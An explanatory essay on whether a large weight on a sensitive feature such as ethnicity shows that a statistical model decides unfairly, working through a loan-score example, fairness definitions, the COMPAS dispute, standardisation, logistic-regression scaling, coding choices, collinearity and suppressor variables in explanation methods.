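# Do Large Weights on a Sensitive Feature Show That a Model Decides Unfairly?

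## What is a weight on a sensitive feature, and what counts as unfair?

Banks, employers and courts often use statistical models to help them sort people. Such a model takes recorded facts about a person, called *features* or inputs, and computes a number from them, the *score*. Somebody then acts on the score, for example by refusing a loan or keeping a defendant in jail until trial. The simplest models multiply each feature by a number, its *weight*, and add up the results. A feature is *sensitive* if it records a characteristic that discrimination law protects, such as race, sex, age or religion. People often take a large weight on a sensitive feature as proof that the model decides unfairly, and a small weight as proof that it does not. Whether either inference is sound depends on what the weight measures and on what "unfair" means.

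### A loan score

Suppose a lender rates the risk of each applicant with this formula:

score = constant + 0.5 A − 0.02 × income + 3 × debt ratio

Income is in thousands of dollars, and the debt ratio is the share of income that goes to debt payments. The sensitive feature, A, equals 1 for members of an ethnic minority, who make up a tenth of applicants, and 0 for everyone else. A high score means high predicted risk, and the lender refuses anyone whose score reaches a fixed threshold. An extra $10,000 of income lowers the score by 0.2, and an increase in the debt ratio from 0.3 to 0.4 raises it by 0.3. Belonging to the minority raises it by 0.5, regardless of income or debt ratio.

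To get the 0.5, the lender collects records of past borrowers, with their features and some outcome y (say, the number of payments each one missed), and a computer searches for the weights that fit those outcomes best. This search is called *training*. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's (2023) textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives least squares as a simple example, in which the computer minimises the sum of (score − y)² over all the past borrowers. The weight on A is therefore the value that, together with the other weights, makes this sum smallest for those particular records. Statisticians call a weight in such a model a *coefficient*.

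Logistic regression, a common choice for yes-or-no outcomes, passes the same kind of weighted sum s through an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^−s), to give a probability between 0 and 1. A weight of 0.5 then multiplies everyone's odds of default by about 1.65, but it changes the probability most for people near 50% and less for people closer to 0% or 100%.

### Three questions about the same number

Someone who objects to the 0.5 could be asking whether the output depends on A, how much A affects decisions, or whether that use of A is unfair. People often treat these as one question, but the answer to one doesn't always settle the others.

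An examiner can test whether the output depends on A by changing A, keeping every other input fixed, and checking whether the output changes. This is a *counterfactual swap*, and the size of the change in output is the model's *reliance* on A. The course slides *Fairness I* write the test as f(x with A = 0) = f(x with A = 1) and point out that if the equation fails for even one input, the model used the feature. For a linear score, the swap needs no data because it changes the score by A's weight, so the score depends on A whenever that weight is not zero.

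Decisions are another matter, because the threshold comes in between. Take the constant as 2 and let the lender refuse at 2.5 or above. Here are three applicants:

| Income | Debt ratio | Score if A = 0 | Score if A = 1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | approved either way |
| $50,000 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.7 | approved if A = 0, refused if A = 1 |
| $30,000 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 3.7 | refused either way |

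All three scores change by the same 0.5, but only the applicant on $50,000 gets a different decision. How much A changes decisions overall depends on how many minority applicants are in that position, which depends on who applies and can't be read from the formula.

Even a complete count of changed decisions would not settle whether the use of A is unfair. Economists distinguish two reasons for treating groups differently (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*). In statistical discrimination, the decision maker uses the sensitive feature for an unprejudiced aim, as when a car insurer charges men more because men have more accidents. In taste-based discrimination, the decision maker gives up profit to avoid dealing with a group, as when an employer passes over exceptionally qualified minority candidates. Models of the two decision makers' behaviour could have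 the same weight on the sensitive feature. Someone may well think both practices wrong, but the argument against each is different, and neither can be made from the weight alone.

### What "unfair" can mean

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) sorts formal definitions of fairness into those that limit the effect of protected characteristics on decisions and those that limit the effect of decisions on disparities between groups. Six meanings of fairness come up most often, and a model can be fair in one sense and plainly unfair in another.

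The meaning closest to the everyday idea of discrimination is direct use of the sensitive feature, which US lawyers call *disparate treatment*. Two loan applicants each earn $50,000 with a debt ratio of 0.4, and the lender approves one and refuses the other because of ethnicity. Corbett-Davies and Goel write the corresponding standard as d(x) = d(x′) for any two people who differ only in protected features, where d is the decision. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, add a legal condition. On their definition direct discrimination requires a non-zero direct effect of the protected feature on the decision, and also some legal instrument that makes this influence illegal. In US lending the law supplies the second part: under the CFPB's *§ 1002.4 General rules*, the official text and commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection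 Bureau, a credit practice that treats applicants differently on a prohibited basis is unlawful. (So a US lender could not lawfully use the formula above.)

*Disparate impact* concerns a rule's effects. Even a rule that never mentions race counts as discriminatory if it shuts out one race far more than another without adequate justification. The standard case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. As Corbett-Davies and Goel recount it, the company had required a high school diploma for promotion since 1955, which drastically cut the number of eligible Black employees. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and held the policy illegal regardless of the company's motive. If the diploma had been necessary for the work, the same disparity would have been legal.

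The legal standing of disparate impact in lending is now in dispute. *Consumer Laws and Regulations*, an archived CFPB manual from 2012, listed disparate treatment and disparate impact as the two main grounds of liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. On April 22, 2026, the bureau removed the "effects test" from its regulation and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the notice on the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* gave July 21 as the rule's effective date and described it as unclear whether courts would agree with the bureau's reading. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the change on October 29, according to Rouzer (2026), writing for the plaintiffs' side in *Trump Administration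 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The concept of disparate impact does not depend on the outcome of that case.

The next three meanings are statistical, and one dispute illustrates all of them. Judges in Broward County, Florida, set bail with the help of COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that built it, denied this. Stanford MSE 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a set of lecture notes, reanalyses the public data on 5,278 Black and white defendants and counts a score of 5 or more as "high risk".

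*Equal decision rates* (also called demographic or statistical parity) hold when the same share of each group gets the favourable decision. COMPAS does not meet this standard, because it labelled 57.6% of Black defendants high-risk but only 33.1% of white defendants. US employment regulators use a rough version of the standard, the four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most-selected group's rate. If a low-risk label counts as selection, the COMPAS rates are 42.4% for Black defendants and 66.9% for white defendants, a ratio of about 63%. Equal rates can still hide bad treatment. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The people it chose carelessly then do worse, and their group gets an undeserved poor record.

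*Equal error rates* (equalised odds) hold when a model makes each kind of mistake equally often for every group. ProPublica based its case on gaps in these rates. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, 42.3% of Black defendants and 22.0% of white defendants had been labelled high-risk. Among those who did have a new arrest, 28.5% of Black defendants and 49.6% of white defendants had been labelled low-risk.

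Northpointe's defence rested on *calibration*, which requires that people with the same predicted risk have the outcome at the same rate, whichever group they belong to. At each COMPAS score, the share of defendants with a new arrest was close for both races. But calibration is a weak guarantee of fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate this with a bank that wants to avoid minority customers. The bank rates applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignores their incomes and credit histories. If both races default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still turn away creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas.

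ProPublica and Northpointe both had their sums right. The two standards collide whenever the outcome is more common in one group, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains for the general case, and the Stanford notes give a short derivation for yes-or-no labels, due to the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova. Let p be the share of a group with a new arrest, PPV the share of high-risk labels that turn out correct, and TPR the share of people with a new arrest whom the label catches. Then the false positive rate has to be

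FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

In the COMPAS data p is 0.523 for Black defendants and 0.391 for white defendants. Imagine a better-behaved tool, with PPV and TPR both at 0.6 in both groups. Its false positive rates would still be about 44% and 26%. No choice of weights gets round this, short of a tool that makes no false accusations or catches nobody. (Arrest is also an imperfect record of offending, since police do not watch all neighbourhoods equally, so part of the difference in p may itself be an injustice.)

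Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva proposed *counterfactual fairness* in 2017. By this definition, a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to the other group. A counterfactual swap changes A and holds everything else fixed, whereas this test also changes everything that A causes. Suppose that discrimination by employers costs a minority applicant $10,000 a year. In the counterfactual world, the applicant's A is 0 and income is $10,000 higher, so the score falls by 0.5 from A and 0.2 from income, or 0.7 in total. If the weight on A were zero, the score would still fall by 0.2.

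Causal definitions of fairness are hard to apply because someone has to specify what causes what. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), whether adjusting for education removes discrimination or conceals it depends on whether caste shaped the education. According to the Stanford notes, no credible causal model exists for COMPAS. The notes also report a more basic objection from Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu, who hold that race partly consists in things like residence, schooling and wealth. On their view, if you change a person's race and hold those things fixed, the result does not describe anyone.

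### What a weight can settle

The weight of 0.5 on A is direct evidence about only one of these meanings of unfairness, direct use. In a linear score, the weight on A is the direct effect of A with the other inputs held fixed. The weight therefore settles whether A has a direct effect on the score, but not whether the law forbids that effect.

Group gaps, meaning differences between groups in average score, decision rate or error rate, are a different kind of quantity. In the loan example the gap in average score between the minority and everyone else is

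0.5 − 0.02 × (difference in average income) + 3 × (difference in average debt ratio).

When average debt ratios are equal, the gap in average scores is 0.5 if minority applicants earn the same as the others on average, 1.0 if they earn $25,000 less, and zero if they earn $25,000 more. The weight is 0.5 in all three cases. Calculating refusal rates requires the full spread of scores around the threshold, and calculating error rates and calibration requires the loan outcomes as well.

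Barocas and colleagues write that statistical criteria "make no reference to the inner workings of the classifier". When group, decision and outcome each take two values, eight numbers (the share of people in each combination) determine whether any such criterion holds. Two lenders whose models have entirely different weights therefore meet or fail the same criteria if those eight numbers match. The calculation of the COMPAS figures above, for example, used only scores, races and arrest records. Judging disparate impact also requires deciding whether the group gap is justified, and judging counterfactual fairness requires a theory of what A causes. A model with zero weight on the sensitive feature can still fail these other tests, because a *proxy*, a seemingly neutral input such as a postcode, can stand in for that feature.

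Reading the weights is a sound test for direct use of a sensitive feature in a plain linear formula, and it takes almost no effort. A weight's sign shows which group the direct effect disfavours. The weight describes exactly what the formula does, with no sampling error, though it has plenty as an estimate of something in the world. The Stanford notes call looking at the list of inputs the easiest check to do and the hardest to defend, but the second criticism is aimed at people who treat a missing race column as proof that a model is fair.

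An examiner who finds a weight of 0.5 on ethnicity in the formula can also raise the matter before the lender has turned anyone away. To compare error rates, the lender must wait, often for years, to see whether loans are repaid, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. To compare decision rates, it needs a batch of applicants whose ethnicity it knows, which it may not have.

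## Does a large weight mean a large effect on decisions?

The size of a weight depends on the units of its feature. In the loan formula, the debt ratio has a weight of 3, ethnicity (A) a weight of 0.5 and income, in thousands of dollars, a weight of −0.02. If the lender records income in dollars, its weight becomes −0.00002, and in millions of dollars it becomes −20, but every applicant's score stays the same. We therefore can't conclude from the weights alone that the debt ratio matters most or that income hardly matters. *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations* (Gelman, 2007) gives an example from real data, a regression of men's earnings (on a logarithmic scale) on their height. The weight on height is 0.024 per inch, 0.00096 per millimetre or 1,549 per mile.

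King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, explains what a fair comparison needs, using an invented formula for yearly visits to the doctor:

visits = 10 − 1.5 × apples per week − 0.25 × oranges per week + 2 × opinion of doctors

One apple prevents 1.5 doctor visits, and one orange prevents 0.25. But if an apple costs 50 cents and an orange 5 cents, a dollar spent on oranges prevents more visits, because it buys twenty oranges, which prevent five visits, or two apples, which prevent three. Both comparisons make sense because each uses a common unit, a piece of fruit or a dollar. Opinion of doctors, rated from 1 to 10, shares no unit with apples, so its larger weight, 2 compared with 1.5, doesn't show that it has a larger effect.

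Ethnicity has no natural unit either, but in the loan formula we can measure its effect in income. Dividing 0.5 by 0.02 shows that belonging to the minority raises an applicant's score as much as losing $25,000 of income, or as much as adding 0.17 to the debt ratio. The $25,000 stays the same whatever unit the lender uses for income, and it shows the size of A's effect much better than the weight of 0.5 does.

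### Average importance and the effect on one person

Statisticians more often compare features by *standardising* them. The standard deviation of a feature measures how far its values typically lie from their average. A weight multiplied by that deviation gives the change in score for a typical difference between applicants. (A full standardised coefficient also divides by the standard deviation of the outcome, which doesn't affect the ranking.) Suppose that the three features are uncorrelated, since correlation brings complications of its own, and that they vary as follows:

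| Feature | Weight, ignoring sign | Standard deviation | Weight × deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of dollars) | 0.02 | 25 | 0.5 |
| Debt ratio | 3 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Ethnicity (A) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

Income goes from last place to first, and ethnicity drops from second place to last. Gelman found a similar reversal in a 1992 survey in which 989 Americans placed themselves on a scale from 1 (strong Democrat) to 7 (strong Republican). The raw weights were −0.98 for being Black and 0.49 for the party of the respondent's parents. After Gelman rescaled the numeric features, the weight on the parents' party was 1.66, much larger in size than the weight on being Black.

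The case for standardising is that people will compare weights anyway, and raw weights are a poor basis for comparison. *Suggested guidelines in reporting results from mediation analysis, standardized or unstandardized?* recommends standardised coefficients for finding the strongest of several predictors. Gelman argues that regressions are common enough to justify a routine method of scaling, even if it doesn't solve the problems of causation or of comparing different datasets.

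King's most serious objection is that a standardised coefficient mixes the relation between a feature and the outcome with how much the feature happens to vary. King shows this with three observations, x = 2, 4, 4 and y = 5, 5, 6. The best-fitting line is y = 4.5 + 0.25x, and the standardised coefficient is 0.50. King then adds a fourth observation that lies exactly on the line, at x = 20 and y = 9.5. The line does not change, but the standardised coefficient nearly doubles, to 0.98. In the same year, Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986) warned epidemiologists against treating such coefficients as measures of effect in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*.

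The problem can arise even when the lender doesn't refit its formula. If it uses the same formula in a town where incomes have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 25, income's figure in the table falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the debt ratio becomes the "most important" feature. *Structural Coefficients in Recursive Models/Evils of Standardization* describes a similar case, in which two populations differ only in the variance of one input and every standardised coefficient differs as a result.

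Standardising a sensitive feature raises a further problem, because the standard deviation of a 0/1 feature depends only on the size of the group. If a share p of applicants belong to the minority, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.3 when p is a tenth. The standardised figure for A would be 0.25 if the minority made up half of all applicants and about 0.05 if it made up one in a hundred, even though every member has 0.5 added to their score whatever the group's size. King therefore advises against standardising 0/1 features. Most statistical software standardises them anyway, according to *Mean centering is not necessary in regression analyses* (Wurm and Reitan, 2025).

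Gelman's own method avoids most of this. It divides numeric features by two standard deviations and leaves 0/1 features alone, because the step from 0 to 1 is two standard deviations in an evenly split population. For the loan formula, the rescaled weights are 1.0 for income, 0.9 for the debt ratio and 0.5 for ethnicity. Gelman concedes that someone could object to this method when one group is small. Two standard deviations of a feature split 90 to 10 are only 0.6, so using the full step from 0 to 1 may overstate the feature's importance in the regression as a whole.

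The low and the high figure for A measure different things. Ethnicity accounts for under 5% of the variance in the lender's scores, because nine applicants in ten have A = 0. That figure helps explain why scores differ across the whole pool, but it doesn't show that a minority applicant faces a penalty worth $25,000 a year. Other averages over all applicants can hide the penalty in the same way, including averages of Shapley values, a popular measure of each input's share in a prediction. The raw weight has the opposite limitation, because it leaves out the size of the group. *Estimation of causal effect measures with the R-package stdReg* criticizes the log odds ratio, which is what a logistic weight amounts to, for giving no direct information about public health impact because it ignores how common an exposure is. For a complaint of discrimination, though, the effect per person has to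 come first. Otherwise a lender could treat a group as badly as it liked, provided that the group was small. King remarks that scholars seldom need to know which variable matters most, and an examiner seldom does either, because ethnicity can matter a great deal to an applicant even if income matters more.

### From scores to risks and decisions

In a lender's logistic regression, the score is the *log-odds* of default, the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds moves a 50% risk to about 62%, but a 5% risk only to about 8%. King gives a shortcut for the slope of the S-shaped curve that relates a feature to the probability of default, b × p(1 − p), where b is the feature's weight and p is the starting probability. With a weight of 0.5, the formula gives rises of 12.5 and 2.4 percentage points, compared with true rises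 of 12.2 and 3.0.

In the example of the three loan applicants, the lender's cut-off of 2.5, if read as log-odds, would mean refusing only people with at least a 92% risk of default, which no lender would want. Subtracting 4 from both the constant and the cut-off lowers the limit to a more sensible 18% and doesn't change any decision.

| Income | Debt ratio | Risk if A = 0 | Risk if A = 1 | Rise (percentage points) | Decision |
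|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.3 | 4.3% | 6.9% | 2.6 | approved either way |
| $50,000 | 0.4 | 14.2% | 21.4% | 7.2 | refused only if A = 1 |
| $30,000 | 0.6 | 31.0% | 42.6% | 11.6 | refused either way |

Ethnicity raises the risk of the applicant on $30,000 the most, yet that applicant's decision doesn't change. The applicant on $50,000 has a smaller rise and loses the loan. The curve is steepest at 50%, but decisions change at the threshold, and a lender can put the threshold anywhere. (If the lender uses the probability to set an interest rate instead, there is no threshold, and the applicant on $30,000 suffers most.)

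With a threshold, A changes the decision only for minority applicants whose score would otherwise fall less than 0.5 below the cut-off, which is between 2.0 and 2.5 on the original scale. Suppose that minority applicants earn $60,000 on average with an average debt ratio of 0.35, and that their scores follow a bell curve with the standard deviations given earlier. Then about 24% of them are in that range, and the lender refuses them because of A. If a more generous lender sets the cut-off at 3.5, the share falls to about 4%. A weight of 0.1 with the original cut-off also changes the decision for about 4%. So a weight of 0.5 at one lender can lead to refusals for about the same share of minority applicants as a weight of 0.1 at another.

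### Comparing weights between logistic models

Even before a threshold is applied, two logistic models' weights on the same feature may not be comparable. Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, shows this with artificial data on who goes to university. In the data, girls go much more often than boys, people with higher IQs go more often, and sex and IQ are uncorrelated. A model with IQ alone gives it a weight of 0.80. Adding sex to the model raises the weight on IQ to 0.99. In ordinary linear regression, adding a feature uncorrelated with IQ would not have changed the weight on IQ.

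To see why, picture each person as having a hidden tendency towards the outcome, which occurs when the tendency passes zero. The features explain part of the tendency, and the rest is random. Nobody observes the tendency, so it has no unit, and logistic regression supplies one by fixing the variance of the random part at 3.29. A useful new feature explains some of what looked random before. Because the method still sets the variance of the smaller random part to 3.29, the whole scale stretches, and the other weights grow with it. In the reverse direction, leaving out an uncorrelated feature with weight c and variance v shrinks a weight b to roughly

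b × √(3.29 / (3.29 + c²v)).

Mood checked the size of this effect on 1,000 simulated datasets of 10,000 people, with a true weight of 1 and an omitted feature of variance 1. When the omitted feature had a weight of 0.5, 1 and 2, the estimated weight averaged 0.95, 0.84 and 0.61, respectively. The formula predicts 0.97, 0.88 and 0.67, so it somewhat understates the shrinkage. If a weight of 0.5 on ethnicity shrank to 61% of its true size, it would appear as about 0.3.

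So if a lender buys better data on its borrowers, its model's weight on ethnicity may rise even though ethnicity has the same relation to default as before. An examiner who ranked lenders by that weight could identify the one with the best data as the worst offender. Mood also warns against comparing weights between groups, samples or years, even when the models use the same features. Weights within one model can still be compared because they scale together, so the $25,000 equivalent still holds. Probabilities are also safer to compare than weights. In the university data, the average predicted probability at each level of IQ was about the same with and without sex in the model.

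Researchers have noticed the warning, and Mood (2017), in *Logistic regression*, reports a widespread change in how they present such results. Buis (2015) disagrees in a reply, *Logistic regression: Why we often can do what we think we can do*. The warning matters when someone treats a difference between two formulas' weights as a difference in bias. It matters less for a formula already in use, because a weight there has the same effect on the computed odds whatever features the lender left out.

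### Coding

A lender can also change the weight on a sensitive feature by recoding it. If A takes the values −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, its weight falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because the two groups are now two units apart. If A keeps the values 0 and 1 but 1 now stands for the majority, the weight becomes −0.5.

With more than two groups, the weights depend on the *reference category*, the group that the software leaves out and compares the others with. It must leave one out because the data can't determine a weight for every group as well as a constant. As *Regression with race-modifiers* points out, adding any number to the constant and subtracting it from every race weight leaves the model unchanged. Suppose there are three groups, P, Q and R. With P as the reference, Q has a weight of 0.5 and R has 0.4. With Q as the reference, P has −0.5 and R has −0.1. Group R seems to have a large penalty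 in the first version and a slight advantage in the second, but every applicant's score is the same in both. Only the differences between groups are fixed, and R is always 0.4 above P and 0.1 below Q.

*Reconsidering the Reference Category* looked at recent tables in two leading journals, *Demography* and *American Sociological Review*, that included race or gender. It found that three in four used a dominant group, such as men or white people, as the reference. That choice makes it easy to compare each minority with the majority, but to compare two minorities, the reader has to subtract one weight from the other.

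Coding matters most when a model contains an *interaction*, a term that lets the effect of one feature depend on another. Suppose the lender's new formula is

score = constant + 1.5 A − 0.02 × income − 0.02 × A × income + 3 × debt ratio.

The effect of A is now 1.5 − 0.02 × income, with income in thousands of dollars. It adds 1.0 to the score of someone on $25,000, adds nothing at $75,000, and subtracts 0.5 at $100,000. The weight of 1.5 is the effect on an applicant with no income. Many analysts *centre* their features first, which means subtracting the average from each value. If average income is $75,000, centring changes the weight on A to 0, but the weight on the interaction stays at −0.02 and all the scores stay the same. An examiner who looked only at the weight on A could therefore report a large penalty from the first version and none from the second, although both penalise poor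 minority applicants and favour rich ones. A zero weight rules out a direct effect only in a formula without interactions.

In Gelman's survey regression, which included an interaction between income and political ideology, the weight on income went from −0.43 to 0.41 after centring and rescaling. The −0.43 was the effect of income for someone with an ideology score of 0, which no one can have on a scale from 1 to 7. Gelman centres by default to avoid this problem. Wurm and Reitan think centring probably makes misreading more likely, because the new weight looks like an overall effect but is still the effect at a single value of the other feature. Both dangers are real, and an examiner can avoid them by calculating the effect of A at several incomes, as above for $25,000, $75,000 and $100,000.

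### Statistical significance

People also call a weight large when they mean that it is *statistically significant*, or too far from zero for chance to be a likely explanation. By a common convention, a weight is significant if it is at least about twice its *standard error*, which estimates how much the weight would vary from one sample to another. Gelman notes that changing units does not affect the ratio of a weight to its standard error. But a tiny weight can still be significant if it is estimated precisely enough.

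Suppose a lender fits its formula to 400 past borrowers and gets a weight of 0.5 on ethnicity with a standard error of 0.3, so the weight is not statistically significant. A larger lender has a million borrowers, so its standard error is about fifty times smaller, at 0.006. Its weight on ethnicity is 0.02, which is equivalent to $1,000 of income and significant by a wide margin. King, Tomz and Wittenberg (2000) give "the coefficient on education was statistically significant at the 0.05 level" as an example of a bad interpretation because it leaves out how much difference education makes.

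Statistical significance matters when we infer from a sample of borrowers whether ethnicity is related to default in general. But if the smaller lender keeps A in its formula, it adds 0.5 to every minority applicant's score, however uncertain the estimate was.

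## What happens to weights when features are correlated?

The loan formula's weight of 0.5 on ethnicity (A) compares minority and majority borrowers with the same income and debt ratio. To estimate such a weight, least squares in effect removes the part of A that the other inputs can predict and relates the rest to the outcome. If the other inputs predict A well, little is left and the estimate becomes unreliable.

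Suppose the lender adds a feature D, which equals 1 for people who live in a certain district, and that its 1,000 past borrowers divide up like this:

| | In the district | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 95 | 5 |
| Majority | 5 | 895 |

The correlation between A and D is 0.94. Only ten borrowers have different values on the two features, so only their records help show whether missed payments go with ethnicity or with the district. The standard errors below assume that income and debt ratio are unrelated to both features, and that missed payments vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 1. With A alone in the formula, its weight has a standard error of about 0.11. Adding D raises that to 0.32, so a true weight of 0.25 could easily come out as 0.7 or −0.2. But the sum of the two weights, which is what the formula adds to the score of a minority borrower in the district,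 still has a standard error of only 0.11. The records therefore give a fairly good estimate of how much to add for such a borrower, but a very poor estimate of how to divide that amount between A and D.

Statisticians call this problem *collinearity*. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, restate the classical result for two inputs rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the difference between their weights is at least

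2σ² / (n(1 − ρ)),

where n is the number of people, σ² is the variance in the outcome that the inputs leave unexplained, and ρ is the correlation. If ρ rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the lender needs twice as many borrowers for the same precision.

### Ridge and lasso

Analysts often stabilise such weights by penalising large ones. *Ridge regression* minimises the squared errors plus a multiple of the sum of the squared weights. Because 0.25² + 0.25² is half of 0.5², ridge tends to split a total weight of 0.5 evenly between two near-duplicate features. *Lasso* instead penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum is the same for 0.25 + 0.25 as for 0.5 + 0, so the penalty doesn't encourage an even split. Small quirks of the data then tend to determine which feature keeps the weight and which one drops to exactly zero.

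Suppose the true weights are 0.25 each. Two batches of 1,000 borrowers, with the same mix of people as above, might give these results:

| Method | Batch 1: A | Batch 1: D | Batch 2: A | Batch 2: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.70 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.70 |
| Ridge (penalty multiplier 20) | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Lasso (penalty multiplier 2) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Caraker and colleagues simplify by treating lasso as always keeping exactly one feature from a correlated group. If least squares had given weights of 0.3 and 0.2, the same lasso penalty would have kept both features.

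One lasso formula has a weight of 0.5 on ethnicity and the other has none, so a counterfactual swap of A changes the score by 0.5 under the first and not at all under the second. But both formulas give the same score to 990 of the 1,000 borrowers. They differ only for the five minority borrowers who live outside the district and the five majority borrowers who live in it. Ridge can mislead in a similar way, because its weight on ethnicity is only 0.13 but nearly all minority borrowers have another 0.31 added for their district.

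### A biased test

Correlation can also put a large weight on a sensitive feature that has nothing to do with the outcome. Suppose an employer wants to predict candidates' ability from a test, and the test understates the ability of one group by 10 points. Half the candidates belong to that group (A = 1). Ability averages 100 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 15, so it is unrelated to A. Since

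test = ability − 10A,

the best predictor of ability is test + 10A, which makes no errors at all. The weight on A is 10 and the weight on the test is 1. Standardising the inputs narrows the difference but doesn't remove A, which still has about a third of the importance of the test.

Group membership, A, is unrelated to ability among all candidates, but it helps to predict ability once the test score is known. Among candidates who scored 100, members of the group have an ability of 110 and everyone else has an ability of 100. A feature that is unrelated to the outcome but improves prediction by cancelling an error in another input is called a *suppressor*.

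If the employer drops A, the formula can no longer correct for the test's bias. Test scores have a variance of 250, of which 225 comes from ability and 25 from bias, so the best slope falls from 1 to 225/250 = 0.9. Predicted ability now averages 95.5 in the group whose ability the test understates and 104.5 in the other, a false gap of 9 points. An employer who hired everyone with a predicted ability of at least 110 would take 14% of the first group and 34% of the second. With A in the formula, the employer would take 25% of each.

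In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) point out that a blood marker might have different normal levels in men and women even though the disease it signals is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so it puts weight on sex. A clinician who sees that weight may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

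Nobody knows how often this happens. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, believe that suppressors are widespread in real data, while the earlier paper calls their practical effect hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields. Detecting a suppressor also requires an outcome measure that is free of the bias in question. If the employer had trained its formula on supervisors' ratings that understated the same group by the same 10 points, the test alone would have predicted the ratings perfectly. The weight on A would then have been zero, but the predictions would still have understated the group by 10 points.

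### Turning weights into patterns

Stefan Haufe and several co-authors made the general argument in 2014, in a paper on brain imaging. A researcher who predicts something from many sensors needs weights that collect the signal and cancel the noise, so a sensor that records nothing but noise can still get a large weight. They proposed converting the weights into a *pattern*, which describes how each input varies with the model's output. In the version that Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) give in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, the conversion for a model with one output is

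pattern = (covariance matrix of the inputs × weights) / variance of the output.

For the biased test, the variance of the test is 250, the variance of A is 0.25, and the covariance between them is −2.5. With weights of 1 and 10, the products are

- test: 250 × 1 − 2.5 × 10 = 225
- A: −2.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 0

Dividing by the variance of the output, 225, gives a pattern of 1 for the test and 0 for A. The suppressor has disappeared.

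The covariance between a 0/1 sensitive feature A and a score equals p(1 − p) times the group gap in average score, where p is the share of people with A = 1. The pattern entry for A is therefore the group gap on a different scale, and it is zero exactly when both groups have the same average score. In the employer's first formula, A has a weight of 10 and a pattern of zero. After the employer drops A, its weight is zero, but the covariance is −2.25, a quarter of the 9-point gap in size. An examiner would therefore object to the first formula if they went by the weights, but to the second if they went by the patterns.

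Patterns also vary less between batches than weights do when inputs nearly duplicate each other. In the lender's two batches, the least-squares weight on ethnicity went from 0.70 to −0.20, but the gap between the groups' average scores only went from 0.51 to 0.46. The tradeoff is that a pattern can't show whether the formula contains A.

### Which explanation methods credit suppressors?

Most methods for measuring how much each input matters to a model give credit to suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for about a dozen methods on a problem with two inputs. One input carries the signal plus noise, and the other, the suppressor, carries only noise. The two noises have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear model gives the suppressor a weight of −c × s₁/s₂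 times the weight on the informative input, which can make it more than twice as large in magnitude.

Permutation importance, which measures how much a model's errors grow after someone shuffles one input, also assigns importance to the noise input whenever c is not zero. So do SHAP (a family of methods for estimating Shapley values), LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations. The linear pattern assigns the noise input zero importance, as do two other methods that average the model's output over people who share a given value of the input. A version of Shapley values that divides up the share of variance explained also assigns it zero, but only if the analyst computes it from the full model instead of retraining on each subset of inputs.

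In *Scrutinizing XAI*, Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 64 pixels. Some pixels carried information about the class of the image, others carried only a shared disturbance, and some carried both. They trained linear classifiers and scored each explanation method on how well it separated informative pixels from uninformative ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6. The linear pattern came close to 1 when the signal was strong, and SHAP scored in between.

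The results above concern linear models. Gjølbye and colleagues extend the idea to non-linear models by fitting a simple linear model around each case and converting its weights into a pattern. In tests on artificial images, their method mostly beat ten alternatives, although simple edge-detecting filters did as well or better when the shapes moved against a correlated background. The method needs enough training data resembling each case, which could be a problem for a small minority.

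### Does the model use a suppressor?

In these tests, a method makes a mistake if it assigns importance to a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. That is the right standard for a scientist who wants to know which features are associated with a disease, but it is less obviously right for someone who wants to know whether an employer's formula uses race.

Haufe and colleagues argue that the criticism also applies to protected attributes. High importance for a protected attribute need not mean that the model uses it, because the model may only be removing that attribute's influence from other inputs. One of their examples has the same form as the biased test, and they point out that the best model's output in that example is independent of the suppressor. Even intervening on the suppressor would not change the output.

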